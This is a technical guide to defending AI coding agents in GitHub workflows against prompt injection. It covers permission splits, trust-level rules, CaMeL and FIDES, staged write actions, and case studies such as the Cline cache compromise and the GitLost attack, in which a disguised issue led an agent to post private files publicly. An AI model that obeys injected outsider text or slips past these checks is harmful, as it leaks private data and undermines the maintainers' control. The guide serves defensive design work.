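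It also replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials that GitHub helps to issue for a particular run. A job needs the `id-token: write` permission to request one. GitHub notes that this permission does not let a job change the repository, but it may still let the job publish to an outside registry, so it belongs only in the release job. A thief who stole such credentials could not have waited until 17 February to publish. Malicious code running inside the release job could still have published immediately, so removing the cache was the more important repair.

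### The Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta proposed a simple test for whether an agent can run unsupervised. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Unlike Willison's three-part combination, the rule includes changes of state, so it also covers forged labels and malicious commits.

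One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that has access to production systems (B) and can change them (C). Meta therefore removes the agent's exposure to untrusted input (A) by filtering what it reads according to who wrote it. A public software library could do this for some of its bug-fixing agent's work, but not when an outsider reported the bug.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

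Ayzenberg's answer preserves the rule but makes it much stricter. A triage agent that labels issues in a real repository changes something the maintainers rely on, so it arguably has all three properties. Cline's agent also had all three, although it appeared to have only A and C because its job held no publishing credentials. It had B through a cache that nobody had counted as access to the release system. Maintainers applying the rule in this case would get the right answer only if they already knew about that connection.

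The phrase "within a session" leaves a similar gap. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Bargury asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's own stored state. It should, because an agent can carry a saved instruction into later sessions, as Gemini CLI did. The same applies to files, labels and cache entries. The next job should treat anything an agent wrote under an outsider's influence as an outsider's input.

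In the Hacker News thread on *New prompt injection papers*, one commenter argued that people who must approve everything will rubber-stamp it, which restores the third property "with extra steps". Another feared that managers would use the rule as an excuse to drop established security practice. Meta itself says that the rule supplements least privilege and that users may confirm warnings blindly. The rule is more useful for rejecting a bad design than for certifying a good one. An agent with all three properties should not run unsupervised, and one that passes still needs the checks on tokens, secrets and shared files.

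### Permissions for the library's three agents

For each of its agents, the library can give a read-only token to the job that runs the model and leave the write action to a second job.

| Agent | Who can start it | The model's job | The second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Anyone who opens an issue | `issues: read`, no shell | `issues: write`, used only to add one of three labels |
| Review | Anyone who opens a pull request | `contents: read` and `pull-requests: read`, no shell | `pull-requests: write`, used only to post a comment |
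| Fixing | Maintainers | `contents: read` and `issues: read`, with a shell | `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write`, used only to push a new branch and open a pull request |

The triage agent chooses between "bug", "question" and "feature request", which requires neither the code nor a shell. If an outsider's text misleads the agent, the worst result should be a wrong label that a maintainer can remove. The second job should reject every other label, especially "approved". It should also use the standard token, so that the labels it adds cannot start the fixing agent. That protection fails if the fixing agent runs on a schedule and searches for labelled issues, so the library should not set it up that way.

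The review agent uses `pull_request_target` because it needs its model key to review pull requests from forks. It reads the changed lines as text and never runs them. This makes it less useful than a reviewer that can run the tests, but the ordinary test workflow can run them in a job without secrets. GitHub's agent workflows are stricter by default. They ignore pull requests from forks and let only accounts with write access start a run. Maintainers who get few outside contributions could reasonably keep those defaults and start each review by hand.

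The fixing agent needs a shell to run tests. It also reads the outsider's crash report, so the maintainers should plan for a run in which it follows a malicious instruction. It can then misuse its model key and write a bad patch, but its token cannot push the patch anywhere. Its shell could still reach the shared cache, as Cline's did, so the library's release workflow must not restore cached files.

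The job that pushes the patch holds `contents: write`, which also lets it merge, tag and release. The maintainers should add rules that block it from changing the default branch or creating tags, and limit it to new branches with a fixed prefix, much as GitHub does for Copilot. The job gets no Workflows permission, because a fix for empty configuration files doesn't require changing a workflow. In the rare case that one does, a maintainer can make the change by hand.

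Using the standard token for this job has another advantage. The tests on its pull request don't run until a maintainer approves the run, so the maintainer can first check whether the pull request changes any tests. An App's token would remove the approval step, but the library would then have to store the App's private key, another long-lived secret that someone could steal.

The standard token has a drawback too. GitHub uses one repository setting to let workflows create and approve pull requests. Once the maintainers turn it on for the fixing agent so it can create pull requests, the job that posts the review agent's comments could also submit an approval. The library therefore has to require a named person's approval before a merge, so that an agent's approval is never enough.

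## Keeping outsiders' text from deciding what the agent does

Narrow permissions limit the harm a misled agent can do. Maintainers can also limit how far an outsider's text influences the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest version of this aim, which is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Simpler measures fall well short of that, but they take little effort and stop some attacks.

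### Filtering by author

The simplest measure is to remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep hidden text written by the project's members and bots. Before the agent starts, a workflow step checks whether the account that posted the text can write to the repository. If it can't, the step deletes the HTML comments from the text, except template comments that exactly match the project's own files. Nakibly and Babo suggest that projects list the markers and template comments they rely on, and review any hidden text that matches neither.

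This requires looking up each author's permissions and maintaining the list. It also deletes good-faith notes from outside contributors, such as a request for review comments in another language, and it leaves instructions in visible text in place.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in automated jobs, replaces the angle brackets around hidden HTML comments with parentheses before it passes an issue's text to the agent, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. The model still reads the comment, so the page's description of the result as safe for AI consumption is too strong. The same step also removes links to unapproved sites and stops the text from notifying people.

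The system can also filter whole items by author, which GitHub calls integrity filtering. A gateway between the agent and GitHub gives each item a trust level, removes those below a minimum that the maintainers set, and logs each removal. GitHub defines four main levels for a public repository:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and every commit on the default branch |
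| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators, pull requests that don't come from a fork, and items by trusted bots and listed users |
| `unapproved` | Items by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items by everyone else, except blocked users |

The default minimum for public repositories is `approved`, which would hide the outsider's crash report from the library's triage agent. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for community triage, but that would still hide reports from people with no association with the project, who probably include many ordinary users, so the agent needs `none`. GitHub advises reviewing the results of a run with `none` before applying them, but the library can reasonably make an exception for three sorting labels that don't start any other job.

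The fixing agent can keep the `approved` minimum, and maintainers can promote individual issues by adding an approval label. A refusal label overrides the promotion, and a block on the author overrides both. If GitHub reports a maintainer as a contributor, the project should list that maintainer as a trusted user.

The filter has several gaps:

- GitHub's rule for approval labels depends on the label being present and doesn't mention who added it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* uses "triaged" as an example. If the library's triage agent could add that label, an outsider's issue might get itself promoted. The maintainers should reserve a label that no agent can apply. They can also use emoji reactions, which count only from sufficiently trusted accounts.
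- Merged content gets the highest level whoever wrote it. The Ghostcommit instructions would therefore pass the strictest filter once someone had merged them.
- Copilot is on the built-in list of trusted bots. If it summarised an outsider's issue in a comment, the summary could have a higher level than the issue.
- The gateway checks what GitHub's tools return. Text that a workflow copies from the event into the prompt goes through the bracket-replacing step instead, so maintainers shouldn't assume that the filter covers it.

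GitHub Next also acknowledges that comments from a compromised maintainer's account would still count as approved, and that the filter can't yet prevent leaks between repositories.

### Marking and detecting untrusted text

When an agent has to read an outsider's text, the prompt can at least mark where that text begins and ends. For the models that screened their census, Nakibly and Babo put the hidden text between delimiters and told the models never to follow it. They also deleted any copies of the delimiters from the text, because an attacker could otherwise write a closing delimiter and make the rest of the text look like part of the operator's prompt. They placed trusted facts, such as the kind of account that posted the item, outside the delimiters.

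Marking adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, so all three of the library's agents should use it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues group it with other heuristics that provide some protection but no guarantee, so the maintainers shouldn't give an agent more permissions just because its prompt is well marked.

A detector requires an extra model call and raises some false alarms. Attackers can reword an instruction or split it across several fields to avoid detection. GitHub Agentic Workflows also runs a detector after the agent finishes. This second model reads the proposed output, the patch and the original prompt, and can stop the run before anything reaches the repository. By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads the agent may well mislead the detector too.

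For the library, any item a detector flags should go to a maintainer. If flagged items were silently discarded, an outsider could suppress a discussion by adding suspicious text to it.

### Reducing free text to typed values

A stronger measure is to have a model without tools read the outsider's text and pass on only an answer of a fixed type, such as a category or a number. Another model or an ordinary program then acts on the answer without seeing the text. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which a "quarantined" model reads the text and a "privileged" model can use tools.

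The answer's type limits how much information the outsider can pass on. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so the triage agent's three labels carry at most about 1.6 bits per issue. That is far too little for an instruction, whereas a free-text summary could repeat the outsider's instruction in full. Constrained decoding enforces the type by preventing the model from generating anything else.

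A file path needs more care because a file name can contain a sentence. The program should accept a path only if it matches an existing file on the default branch. In a library with 400 files, the path then carries fewer than nine bits of information. It can still be wrong and may send the fixing agent to a sensitive file unrelated to the crash.

A yes-or-no answer from untrusted text can be enough to approve a malicious pull request. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise that a model's verdict should never open a security gate by itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, allow a policy to accept such an answer because it carries only one bit. Their example is an assistant that checks whether an email asks for a meeting and then creates a calendar event.

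Typed extraction is one ingredient of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The table applies each pattern to the library.

| Pattern | How it works | A use in the library | What an outsider can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and doesn't see their results | Choosing one of three labels | Which label it picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Reading an issue, editing code, running tests and opening a pull request | The content of the patch |
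| Map-reduce | Separate model calls read one item each and return restricted answers | Asking whether each older issue reports the same crash | The answer about the outsider's own issue |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles extracted values by name, without seeing them | Putting a reported version number into a reply | The version number |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Extracting a file path and notifying that file's maintainer | The path, and so who gets the notice |
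| Context minimisation | The system removes the request after turning it into a query | Answering a question from the documentation pages that a search finds | Which pages it finds |

These patterns have serious drawbacks when an agent has to write code. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a software engineering agent, the agent sees untrusted code and documentation only as a strictly formatted description of the code's functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The agent loses the explanations and code examples. The library's fixing agent could similarly receive only an error type, a version number and a file path. That might be enough to fix the crash on an empty file, but harder bugs often depend on details that these fields would leave out. The paper sketches designs but doesn't measure how much worse they would make the agent's work.

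### The trust-level rule

A more general approach is to record where every value came from. Let t(x) be the trust level of a value x, with 0 for outsiders, 1 for contributors and 2 for maintainers. If an agent derives y from several inputs, y gets the lowest level among them:

t(y) = min(t(x₁), t(x₂), …, t(xₙ))

Each write action a has a threshold θ(a). If y is the agent's request for that action, the action runs only if:

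t(y) ≥ θ(a)

Costa and colleagues write the same rule with the order reversed. They put trusted data below untrusted data and take the higher of the two.

Suppose the outsider's issue claims that a maintainer has already checked it. The workflow takes the issue's level from GitHub's record of the posting account, so the claim might persuade the model but can't raise the level above 0. The library could then set these thresholds:

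| Requested action | Inputs and their levels | Level of the request | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the label "bug" | Maintainers' instructions (2), issue (0) | 0 | 0 | Runs |
| Add the label "approved" | Maintainers' instructions (2), issue (0) | 0 | 2 | Stops |
| Push a patch to a new branch | Maintainer's assignment (2), library code (2), issue (0) | 0 | 0 | Runs |
| Merge the patch | Maintainer's assignment (2), library code (2), issue (0) | 0 | 2 | Stops |

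Under this rule alone, nobody could merge a fix that the agent based on the outsider's report. The maintainers therefore need a deliberate exception, called an endorsement. When a maintainer reviews the patch and approves its commit hash, that exact commit rises to level 2 and can pass the merge threshold, but a later commit starts again at 0.

The rule is also hard to apply inside a model. Anything in the prompt may influence the reply, so a cautious system gives the reply the lowest level of anything in the prompt. If the fixing agent searches old issues and finds one comment from an outsider, every later request in that session drops to 0, even requests unrelated to the comment.

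Integrity filtering avoids this by keeping low-trust items out of the prompt. If every input has at least level 2, so does everything the agent derives from them. But the agent then can't use the outsider's report at all.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 let an agent use untrusted data without giving the data control over the whole session. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

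1. A planning model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, so that a policy can use those tags to block a tool call.

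An injection can change an extracted value, but it can't send new instructions to the planning model. The tags are still necessary because a false value can do harm even in a good plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a quarantined model extracting an email address from an untrusted message. The address keeps its untrusted tag, so a policy can stop the agent from sending anything there. The paper also proves, for its formal model, that changing untrusted data can't change any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee depends on the original data being labelled correctly.

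CaMeL seems a poor fit for open-ended debugging, where the next step often depends on the last error message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Adapting CaMeL also takes work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) included it in one benchmark but left it out of a second because its interpreter and benchmark-specific policies did not fit the second setup. A project using CaMeL would have to write policies for its own GitHub tools.

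Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) keeps the usual agent loop. When a tool returns data below the session's trust level, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the session keeps its level. A policy can set a separate trust threshold for each part of a request. For the library, the decision to open a pull request and the choice of branch could require level 2, while the patch could be at level 0.

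Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, now an old model. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or misclassified.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
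|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy check stopped the attacks, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost to the check. The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under a policy. However, average completion across the four settings fell from 84% for an unprotected agent to 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under a policy grew to 16 points, so current models may lose less usefulness.

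The zero in the attack column is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the researchers labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real project has to choose which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will appear. The researchers also did not count some attacks that changed text without changing which tools the agent used. That may be a minor problem for an agent that summarises email, but a coding agent writes its patch as text, and one changed line can introduce a vulnerability.

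Many banking tasks failed because they asked the agent to read an untrusted file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the later actions as intended. A request to fix the bug in an outsider's issue likewise asks the agent to act on untrusted text.

None of these figures comes from coding tasks. Integrity filtering is the closest application to repositories, but GitHub Next, which compares its approach to FIDES, reports neither attack success rates nor task completion. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods of tracking data add substantial running time, and that many defences require a person's decision when an action violates a policy. In an unattended workflow nobody is available to decide, so the workflow has to stop or leave the request for later.

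The library's maintainers probably don't need a full tracking system for a project of its size. They can treat every run that reads an outsider's text as level 0 from start to finish, and enforce the thresholds in the job that carries out the write actions. This is cruder than FIDES, but it doesn't require tracking values inside a run.

### Authenticating a marker

The same rule applies to the hidden markers that a project's agents leave for one another. Suppose the library's fixing agent posts a marker to claim an issue, so that a second run doesn't start on the same bug. Before acting on the marker, a program should:

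1. Read the posting account from GitHub's own field and ignore any name inside the marker.
2. Accept the marker only if that account is on the project's list of trusted bots and maintainers.
3. Reject the comment if anyone has edited it.
4. Check that the marker names the issue or commit to which it applies, so that a copy from elsewhere has no effect.

Nakibly and Babo suggest checking either a list of accounts or the author association. The list is safer, since the association doesn't prove write access.

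An account check can still fail if a trusted bot repeats an outsider's text. The outsider could put a marker in a pull request description, and if the review agent quoted it, the marker would then come from the project's own bot. To prevent this, the job that posts the comment should remove anything resembling a marker from the model's text before adding its own marker. The account also doesn't show whether the triage job or the review job wrote a marker, because workflows that use the standard token all post as `github-actions[bot]`.

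These checks are probably enough for a claim on an issue, since a forged claim only delays a fix. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible, structured signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. Anyone can comment on a public issue, so the program reading the comments has to get every check right. GitHub rejects an outsider's attempt to add a label before any agent can see it.

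The workflow should still confirm that a maintainer added the label, not an agent or an issue template. A label also stays on an issue after someone edits the text. A check result applies to only one commit, so it is better for approving code, as long as the pull request can't change the job that produces it.

### When the untrusted text is the task

Filters and trust levels work best when the agent can do its job without following instructions in outsiders' text. Bug reports and feature requests are harder to handle because the maintainers want the agent to act on the sensible ones.

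Suppose the outsider's crash report proposes that the library return its default settings when a configuration file is empty. The proposal is openly stated and contains no instructions to an agent. But a program that uses the library may read its access rules from that file. Now, an empty file crashes the program, which keeps everyone out. After the change, the program might start with no restrictions. The outsider may have planned this or may only want the crash to stop.

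The trust-level rule gives the patch level 0 in either case. It can keep the patch on a new branch until a maintainer approves it, but it can't distinguish an honest request from a dishonest one. The Kings_Herald attack would have posed the same problem if the user had openly proposed the million-point award as a feature. An approval label shows that someone accepted the issue, not that the request is honest. It also raises the trust level of the whole text, including any hidden part that the maintainer didn't read.

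The maintainers can reduce the problem by separating the report's factual claim, that an empty file crashes the library, from its request. An agent can check the claim by writing its own test and running it in a job without secrets. It shouldn't run a script the outsider supplied, because the script could do anything the job permits.

The request is about what the library should do instead, which a maintainer has to decide. The maintainer could write one sentence in the assignment asking for a clear error message when the file is empty. The agent fixing this bug then doesn't need to read the issue, and the instruction that determines the library's behaviour has level 2.

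This takes a maintainer's time, and it won't work for every bug. Some reports contain details that the agent needs and nobody can easily restate. Then the agent has to read the issue, and the patch stays at level 0 until someone reviews it. The reviewer should compare the patch with the maintainer's sentence, because comparing it with the issue would show only that the agent did what the outsider asked.

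## Separating the agent that proposes from the job that writes

The thresholds in the library's write job are useless if an agent can bypass that job. If the process that runs the model also holds a write token, an outsider who takes over the agent can call GitHub directly and skip every check. Staged outputs prevent this by letting the agent only request a write action, which a separate job checks and carries out.

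GitHub Agentic Workflows separates the agent from the job that writes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported in November that the system was out of preview. A maintainer describes the task in a Markdown file and lists at the top which write actions the agent may request. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow with separate jobs for the agent, the checks and the writes. GitHub calls the permitted actions "safe outputs", but the name refers to the route an action takes, and the action's content can still be harmful.

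### One request, step by step

Suppose a maintainer assigns the fixing agent the crash on empty configuration files.

1. The agent's job starts with a read-only token. The agent reads the repository, edits a local copy and runs the tests.
2. When the patch is ready, the agent calls a tool named `create_pull_request` with a title and a description. The server behind this tool can add to a file but has no access to GitHub. It checks that the request has the right fields and records it as one line of structured data.
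3. The job masks any secrets it recognises in its files, then uploads the request and the patch as artifacts, which are files that GitHub stores for later jobs.
4. A detection job, which also has no write permission, examines the request and the patch for signs of an attack.
5. If it finds none, a write job with `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write` applies the remaining checks, pushes a branch and opens the pull request.

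The agent gets a success message at step 2, before the pull request exists. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that this message only confirms the system recorded the request. The agent may therefore report that it opened a pull request even if a later job rejects the request, so maintainers should rely on the write job's result.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the system to check the fields, count the requests, clean the text, remove links to unapproved sites and confirm that the agent may write to the target repository, in that order, before the write job calls GitHub. If there are too many requests of one type, the job rejects the whole batch. An outsider who gets the review agent to request a second comment could therefore suppress the legitimate first one, which is a nuisance but safer than posting both.

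By default, one run can create at most one issue, one comment and one pull request, make five calls to add labels, and post ten review comments. The agent can't normally choose where its comment goes, because the write job takes the target from the event that started the run. Setting the target to `*` lets the agent choose, but the library's maintainers have no reason to do this.

Three of the available actions would undo much of the separation: requesting a merge, starting another workflow, and approving a workflow run that is waiting for a person. Approving a waiting run would remove the pause in which the library's maintainers check whether the fixing agent's pull request changes any tests. GitHub describes merging as experimental and requires certain policy checks first. The library should declare none of these actions. If it leaves out the list of outputs entirely, GitHub still lets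 an agent create one issue unless the maintainers turn that off.

### The detection stage

According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detector returns three yes-or-no values (for prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious patch) and a list of reasons. Any "yes" stops the run before the write job starts. Because the detector also receives the original prompt, it can compare what the agent did with what the maintainers asked for.

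Text that fools the agent may also fool a detector built on the same model, but maintainers can choose a different model for this job. They can also add conventional scanners or use those alone. An outsider can't use written instructions to make a conventional scanner approve a patch, but the scanner can still miss a disguised secret, as GitHub's did when the Copilot agent leaked encoded credentials. *Threat Detection* gives no figures for how often the model catches an attack or raises a false alarm, so having a detector doesn't justify loosening the library's permissions.

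According to the documentation, the run also stops if the detector itself fails. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request from 12 July in GitHub's own repository, shows an exception. It contains an automated notice from a workflow whose detector "failed to produce results". The workflow was in a "warn mode", so it opened its own pull request anyway and asked for a manual review. That may be acceptable in a project where somebody reads the warning, but maintainers who expect a block should confirm that their version and settings provide one.

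### If an outsider controls the agent completely

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent can be compromised. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an ordinary workflow job shares one trust domain, so a compromised agent could read any password in the job's environment variables or configuration files. Agentic Workflows therefore runs the agent in its own container, an isolated environment on the runner. A separate proxy holds the model key and adds it to the agent's requests. A gateway holds the credentials for GitHub's tools, and a firewall controls which websites the agent can reach.

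The table assumes that the maintainers have kept these protections on and that an attacker can run any code inside the agent's container.

| What the attacker wants to do | Does the design prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Push, merge or publish directly | Yes | The agent's job has no write token |
| Request an action the maintainers didn't declare | Yes | The write job carries out only declared actions |
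| Copy the model key | Yes | The key stays in the proxy |
| Use the model at the project's expense | No | The proxy accepts requests from the agent's container |
| Send data to a site of the attacker's choice | Mostly | The firewall blocks sites that are not on its list |
| Put private information in a permitted comment | Not reliably | The comment is an allowed action, and the checks may not recognise the information |
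| Put a vulnerability in a patch | Not reliably | The detector or a reviewer has to notice it |

GitHub says the "yes" answers could stop being true if an attacker found a flaw in the layer underneath, which includes the firewall, the gateway, the container software and the operating system. The fourth row is also why the library still needs a spending limit on its model key.

Misconfiguration is a more likely problem. InfoQ points out that the protections do not cover write permissions that a maintainer gives the agent directly, or custom jobs that process its output. In strict mode, the compiler rejects any workflow whose agent has write permissions. A custom job is harder to check automatically, because its author decides what it does with the agent's text. If the job pastes that text into a shell command, an outsider may be able to run code with the job's write access.

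A read-only token also doesn't stop the agent from writing files that a more privileged process will use. In the specification's example, an attacker has the agent plant a folder with false Git settings that name a different repository. A process that holds a GitHub token later looks for the right folder and could run Git in the planted one. GitHub's software first consults a list of folders fixed when the workflow was compiled and checks the target repository against the maintainers' list, but some redirection remains possible, according to the specification.

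Saved files carry the same risk, as the Cline attack showed. An agent influenced by an outsider might save a false result that a more trusted run later loads. GitHub gives each trust level its own cache entries to prevent this.

### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack in which an agent leaked private files even though GitHub's separation of reading and writing appears to have worked as designed. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attacker with no account in the victim's organisation who files an issue in one of its public repositories and gets back data from its private ones.

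The agent in Noma's test ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and description, and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Noma's issue looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. It included a question about the README of a private repository. An automated process assigned the issue, and the assignment started the agent. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that the agent then fetched README files from public repositories and a private one, and posted them in a public comment.

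Noma had to try several wordings before the protections failed. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* says that they failed when the researchers added the word "additionally". Blocking that one word would achieve little. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ suggested that it made the request look like part of the agent's existing task rather than a new instruction, which is plausible but only one reader's guess.

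Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's research, told The Register that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. This is true where an automated process assigns new issues, but if a maintainer assigns them by hand, the issue must also look worth assigning. The automatic assignment probably also explains how the attack got past GitHub's default rule that only accounts with write access can start a run. The account that assigned the outsider's issue started the agent.

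There was little in the comment for the checks on the write action to block. The maintainers had declared that the agent could comment, and it commented on the issue that had started the run. The detector's definition of a leaked secret covers API keys, tokens, passwords and other credentials. A private README may contain none of these, so a detector working as documented could let it through. A rule against commenting on other repositories would not have helped either, because the agent took the material from the private repository and posted it on the public issue that had started the run.

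Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability. It looks more like a dangerous configuration that the product allowed, since the attack needed a workflow that could read private data, took in text from an outsider and replied in public. These are Willison's three capabilities, and the attack repeats a pattern Invariant Labs had shown with a desktop agent a year earlier. Levi's own explanation supports this reading, since he attributes the leak to a mismatch between what the agent can access and where its input comes from. The product is still partly to blame, because a team could easily have given the agent wider read access to make it more helpful and relied on the write checks to keep it safe.

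### GitHub's response

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions, although it knew Noma planned to publish. Noma said no code change could fix the problem and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when The Next Web published the article.

GitHub's software now addresses this kind of leak. The October specification lists private-to-public exposure as a threat and describes a default guard against it. The July pull request that contained the detector's warning also mentions a setting called `forcePublicRepos`, whose name suggests it limits the agent to public repositories. If it does, it should stop an attack like Noma's. Neither document mentions GitLost, and it is unclear whether the guard was active in the version Noma tested.

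Maintainers can turn the guard off when they want an agent to publish private material. In July, strict mode rejected a blanket exemption but accepted one for named tools. Under the October specification, strict mode rejects both. A workflow outside strict mode can still opt out with only a warning, so teams whose agents read private repositories should use strict mode.

### Settings that would have prevented the leak

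The most reliable fix is a credential that can't read the private repository. GitHub's FAQ says that a workflow needs a personal access token to read other repositories. GitHub's built-in token is limited to the workflow's own repository, so with that token Noma's agent couldn't have read or posted the private README, even if it had followed every instruction in the issue. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that the built-in token was now enough to run these workflows, which removes one reason for storing a broader one.

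Some organisations do need an agent that reads several repositories. They have a few options:

- The `repos` setting limits the agent to named repositories or to public ones. As GitHub Next explains, it can narrow the access that a token gives but never widen it. Setting it to `public` would have blocked Noma's request.
- An agent that only adds labels from a short list has no way to publish a file. A team that wants written replies could have a person approve each comment before it appears.
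- A workflow that reads private code could run in a private repository and report only there.

Integrity filtering might have helped, unless the workflow copied the issue's text straight into the prompt, where the filter doesn't apply. Noma also advises cleaning users' text before the model reads it, but that would do little here because the issue was ordinary English, with no code or hidden comment to remove.

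The library's code is public, so a leaked README would not matter. But suppose the maintainers also keep a private repository for reports of unfixed vulnerabilities. If the triage agent checked new crashes against those reports, an outsider could submit crashes to find out what the reports contain. The maintainers should therefore do this comparison themselves, or have a separate agent do it and reply only in the private repository.

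### Building and testing a stranger's code

The fixing agent needs a further kind of containment because it has to build the library and run its tests. Both steps execute code from the repository, since installation scripts, build files and tests are all programs. Zhu and colleagues found that running this code can leak a secret even when the agent has never opened the malicious file.

Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated a related attack in June 2026 in which a setup script fetched the harmful command only when it ran. A person or model reading the repository beforehand would have found no malicious command, and a prompt asking the user to approve the script would not have shown one either. Automatic command approval, which the AI Now Institute examined in July 2026, removes even the chance for a user to question why a project needs the script. In both cases,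 the damage depends mostly on what the environment contains and where it can send data.

A disposable environment limits the first of these. GitHub normally gives each job a new virtual machine, so a malicious program can't remain there for the next run. Agentic Workflows also restricts what the agent can see and change on that machine. The agent can use the installed compilers and other programs, but most of the host's files are read-only, and GitHub hides selected folders behind empty ones.

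GitHub chose not to build a more closed environment. *Under the hood* explains that coding agents need compilers, interpreters and scripts, and that installing all of these inside the container would duplicate existing setup work and require access to more websites. The agent therefore sees more of the machine than a triage agent would need, which is another reason for the library to give only the fixing agent a shell.

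The patch, the requests and any cache entries that the job saved remain after the machine is deleted. A maintainer's laptop is riskier because it isn't deleted after each run and may hold publishing passwords and access to private repositories. A maintainer running an agent on an outsider's branch should use a temporary virtual machine or container that has neither.

### Choosing which sites the agent can reach

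A network allowlist limits where a malicious program can send data. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers can allow individual domains or preset groups of sites, such as those for Python or Node packages. A proxy blocks all other domains. Strict mode rejects wildcards, which would allow every subdomain of a site.

If the list of allowed domains is too short, the agent may be unable to work. In the July pull request, a notice from one of GitHub's automated tests showed that a build had failed and that the firewall had blocked `proxy.golang.org`, which supplies Go packages. The block seems likely to have caused the failure, though the notice doesn't confirm it. A maintainer who saw this would naturally add the domain, which is reasonable if the build needs it. But the notices in that pull request also list several Google login and browser addresses that a build almost certainly doesn't need.

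Stolen data could leave through any permitted site. For example, some package sites accept uploads, and an attacker's instructions could include a password for the attacker's own account there. The firewall would allow the upload because the domain is approved. An allowlist therefore works best when the environment contains nothing worth stealing.

The library could install its dependencies in a step before the agent starts, so that the fixing agent could run the tests with access to very few sites. However, the installation step may run outside the agent's container, where the firewall doesn't protect it. It should therefore use only the default branch and fixed package versions, and should never install packages specified in an outsider's pull request.

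If an outsider's code runs during the tests, it can interfere with their output. The fixing agent's report that everything passed could then be wrong, even if the agent reported exactly what it saw. The ordinary test workflow should therefore rerun the tests on the commit that the write job pushed.

### Copilot, Claude Code and Codex

GitHub Agentic Workflows can run Copilot, Claude or Codex as its agent, and it separates the agent from the job that writes in the same way for all three. Maintainers can also use the vendors' own integrations, which handle writing to the repository differently.

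| Integration | Who can start it by default | How its changes reach GitHub | Limit on what it can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Users who assign it a task, or who set it to run on a schedule or event | It pushes commits while it works | New branches whose names begin with `copilot/`; no approvals or merges |
| Claude Code Action | Accounts with write access | It uses the credentials available to its job | Whatever those credentials allow |
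| Codex action | Accounts with write access | It depends on how the maintainers build the workflow | Whatever the job's token allows |
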